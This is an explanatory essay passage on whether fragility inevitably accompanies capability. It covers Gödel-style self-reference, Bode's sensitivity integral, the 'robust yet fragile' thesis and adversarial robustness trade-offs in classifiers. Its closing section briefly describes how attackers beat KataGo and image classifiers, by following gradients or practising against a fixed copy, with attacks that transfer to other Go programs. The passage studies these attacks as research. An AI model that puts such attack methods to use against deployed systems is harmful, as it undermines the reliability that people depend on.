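The argument has three premises: for every player, some sound would shatter it; a perfect player can reproduce every sound; and the sound a player makes acts on the player itself. If all three hold, a perfect player can play the sound that shatters it, so no player can be both perfect and safe.

Hofstadter meant the story to illustrate a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that can express basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the axioms can't prove, roughly "this statement has no proof from these axioms". The theorem doesn't apply to axioms too weak to express such a statement. Adding the statement as a new axiom doesn't help, because the same method produces another unprovable statement for the enlarged set.

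This is a strong result because a failing case always exists, a mechanical recipe finds it, and no repair of this kind removes the problem. But the theorem doesn't measure how far failing cases are from ordinary ones, so it gives no reason to expect failures close to ordinary cases. The Tortoise's records are special constructions, unlike a Bach recording with a faint hiss added.

The third premise is the weak one when the argument is applied to other machines. A player whose loudspeaker stood in another room would survive every record. A player that rejected one dangerous record in a billion would survive too, and no listener would notice the imperfection. Gödel's proof needs a statement about the system's own proofs, and an image classifier has no equivalent, because whether a photograph shows a cat doesn't depend on what the classifier will answer. Other tasks can be built so that the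 right answer does depend on the system's answer. For example, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always predict whether other programs will eventually stop, since someone can write a program that consults the predictor about itself and does the opposite.

Like the attackers of KataGo, the Tortoise works from knowledge of the particular machine. But their attacks are possible because KataGo plays imperfectly, whereas the Tortoise's method would work even on a record player with no defects.

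### Seizures at right angles

The vampires in Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006) seem to closely fit the argument that brittleness comes with capability. They are an extinct kind of human that geneticists have brought back to life. They are extraordinary pattern-matchers who can see both interpretations of an ambiguous drawing at once, but they have seizures when they see large intersecting right angles. This is the novel's explanation for vampires' legendary fear of the cross.

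The book's appendix of invented science attributes the vampires' seizures to cross-wiring between the brain cells that detect vertical lines and those that detect horizontal lines. When both fire over a large part of the visual field, they set off a runaway response. Large right angles hardly ever occur in nature, so natural selection did not remove the fault. It spread through the population by chance and became fatal only when people started to put up buildings. The fault and the vampires' brilliance are both features of their unusual brains, but the book never claims that the brilliance depends on the cross-wiring. In the story, vampires remain brilliant while taking drugs that prevent the seizures.

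If the seizures were a by-product of the vampires' ability, a more able vampire would be more vulnerable, and any cure would make it less able. If they are a fault that natural selection never had occasion to remove, a few thousand years among right-angled buildings might have removed them and left the ability intact. An engineer has to choose between skill and safety when a system's failures are a by-product of its skill, but needs wider training when they come from cases the system never encountered.

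KataGo's trouble with rings comes mostly from missing experience, since self-play seldom produces them. But the attempts at repair show that such a failure can still be very hard to fix. Wu's rings come in more varieties than any training run could cover one by one, whereas vampires need protection from only one simple pattern.

The example is a weaker argument for inevitability than Hofstadter's. It makes plausible the claim that any process of selection or training leaves some faults uncorrected, because no such process can cover every possible input. But a system may handle an untested input correctly, and simple systems have untested inputs too. Human photosensitive epilepsy is a real case of patterns causing seizures, but people can have it without being gifted observers.

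### Bode's conservation law

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines steady, contains a genuine conservation law of this sort. A feedback controller measures how far a machine has drifted from its target and pushes it back, as cruise control does when a car meets a hill. The law concerns disturbances that rise and fall at a regular frequency ω. Let L(iω) be a complex number describing what one trip round the loop, through the controller and the machine, does to such a wave. Its size gives the change in strength and its angle gives the shift in timing. Feedback then multiplies the effect of the disturbance by |S(iω)|, where

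$$S = \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If |S| is below 1, feedback suppresses the disturbance, and if it is above 1, feedback makes things worse. The engineer Hendrik Bode found in the 1940s that the two must balance:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega \;=\; \pi \sum_k \mathrm{Re}(p_k)$$

The numbers p on the right give how fast deviations grow in the loop's components without feedback. If deviations don't grow, the right side is zero. Suppression counts as negative in the integral and amplification as positive, so suppression at some frequencies then requires an equal amount of amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. Gunter Stein, a control engineer cited in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019), described it as "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

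This happens because a correction always arrives a little late. The delay hardly matters for a slow disturbance, but at some higher frequency the disturbance has already reversed by the time the correction arrives, so the correction adds to it. A stronger controller suppresses slow disturbances better, but it also adds more to these faster ones.

In a simple feedback loop with L(s) = k/(s(s + 1)), where k is the controller's strength, a stronger controller reduces slow disturbances more but amplifies some faster ones more. With k = 2, feedback shrinks a disturbance of frequency 0.5 to 31% of its size, but it amplifies disturbances above frequency 1, to as much as 1.8 times their original size. Raising k to 8 shrinks the slow disturbance to 7%, but the worst amplification rises to 3.0 times.

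The law holds under three conditions:

- The system is linear, and its behaviour doesn't change over time.
- The loop with feedback is stable.
- L falls off at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω².

The last condition matters because if L(s) = k/s, which falls off only as 1/ω, feedback suppresses disturbances at every frequency. Another paper titled *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the balance between suppression and amplification to how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it, and feedback does speed the system up when L(s) = k/s. Real machines can't respond that quickly at very high frequencies, so the condition usually holds in practice.

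Balancing a stick on a fingertip is harder than the case where amplification and suppression cancel out. The stick falls by itself, so the right side of the equation is positive and amplification must exceed suppression. A stick a quarter as long falls twice as fast, which doubles the excess.

The equation alone doesn't force a large peak, since the amplification could be spread thinly over a vast range of frequencies. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) proves a stronger version for machines that are unstable without control. It concerns T = 1 − S, which measures how strongly errors in the sensors affect the machine. If M₁ is the largest value of |T| within a chosen band of frequencies and M₂ is the largest at any frequency, then

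$$c_1 \ln M_1 + c_2 \ln M_2 \ge 0$$

for positive constants c₁ and c₂ that depend on the band and the machine. Pushing M₁ below 1 makes the first term negative, so M₂ has to rise above 1. If the constants were equal, the product of M₁ and M₂ would have to be at least 1, so halving M₁ would double the smallest value that M₂ could have.

Bode's law meets three of the tests for exploitable failure. Whenever feedback suppresses anything, a harmful disturbance exists. An engineer can find it by computing |S| at each frequency, and redesigning the controller only moves it. The closeness test fits less well, because in a linear system a tiny disturbance has a proportionally tiny effect, and the law limits how much the system magnifies it. Designers usually place the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are rare. This works very well against wind and bumpy roads, but an opponent could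 choose exactly those frequencies.

### Robust yet fragile

Marie Csete and John Doyle extended the idea to complex systems in general in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (2002). They argued that most of the complexity in advanced machines and living cells exists to make them robust against common disturbances, and that this complexity also creates new, rarer ways to fail. One of their examples is the Boeing 777. Its computers help it cope with storms and changing loads, but microscopic faults in a few chips or a software error could disable it.

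For feedback loops that meet Bode's conditions, a theorem shows that some fragility is unavoidable. For whole aircraft and cells, fragility is a well-supported pattern in how engineers and evolution build things. The pattern makes fragility likely somewhere in a complex system, but it doesn't determine how much there is, how close it lies to normal operation or how hard it is to find. Designers can add spare computers and test rare cases, which leaves some fragility but may make failures much rarer.

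Adversarially trained networks sometimes show a similar pattern. The digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested became so insensitive to small changes that they missed changes that turned one digit into another. Dong Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks handle noise and blur better but fog and low contrast worse, since it mainly reduced their sensitivity to fine detail. However, training on more varied distortions lessened the conflict. If robustness were conserved as Bode's integral is, varied training could only have moved the errors from one kind of distortion to another.

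### Do the theorems carry over to classifiers?

Bode's proof depends on a linear system that reacts to disturbances over time and can't respond before they arrive. An ordinary image classifier isn't linear, receives the whole picture at once and has no feedback loop in which a late correction could do harm. A conservation law covering every classifier would also contradict Yang and colleagues' proof that, if the categories are far enough apart, some classifier labels every image correctly and withstands every attack within the budget.

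The nearest equivalent applies to categories that overlap. *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, a classifier can become less sensitive to manipulation only by becoming less accurate. The proof starts from the decision boundaries that give the highest accuracy and shows that moving them can reduce sensitivity, though any such move must lower accuracy. But if accuracy changes smoothly as the boundaries move, it is nearly flat around its maximum, so the first small gain in robustness reduces accuracy very little. Like Dobriban and colleagues' results, the theorem establishes that a trade-off exists, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is steep.

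Neither Hofstadter's argument nor the "robust yet fragile" thesis is a theorem about classifiers. Of the general arguments, only concentration of measure gives a mathematical reason for failures to lie close to ordinary inputs, and that argument depends on how widely the inputs are spread.

Attacks are easy to find for a more practical reason. An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can follow the gradient. KataGo's attackers had no gradients, but they could practise for as long as they liked against a copy that never changed. Keeping a program private would make this harder but would not make the program safe, since Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. Tseng and colleagues suggest instead updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.
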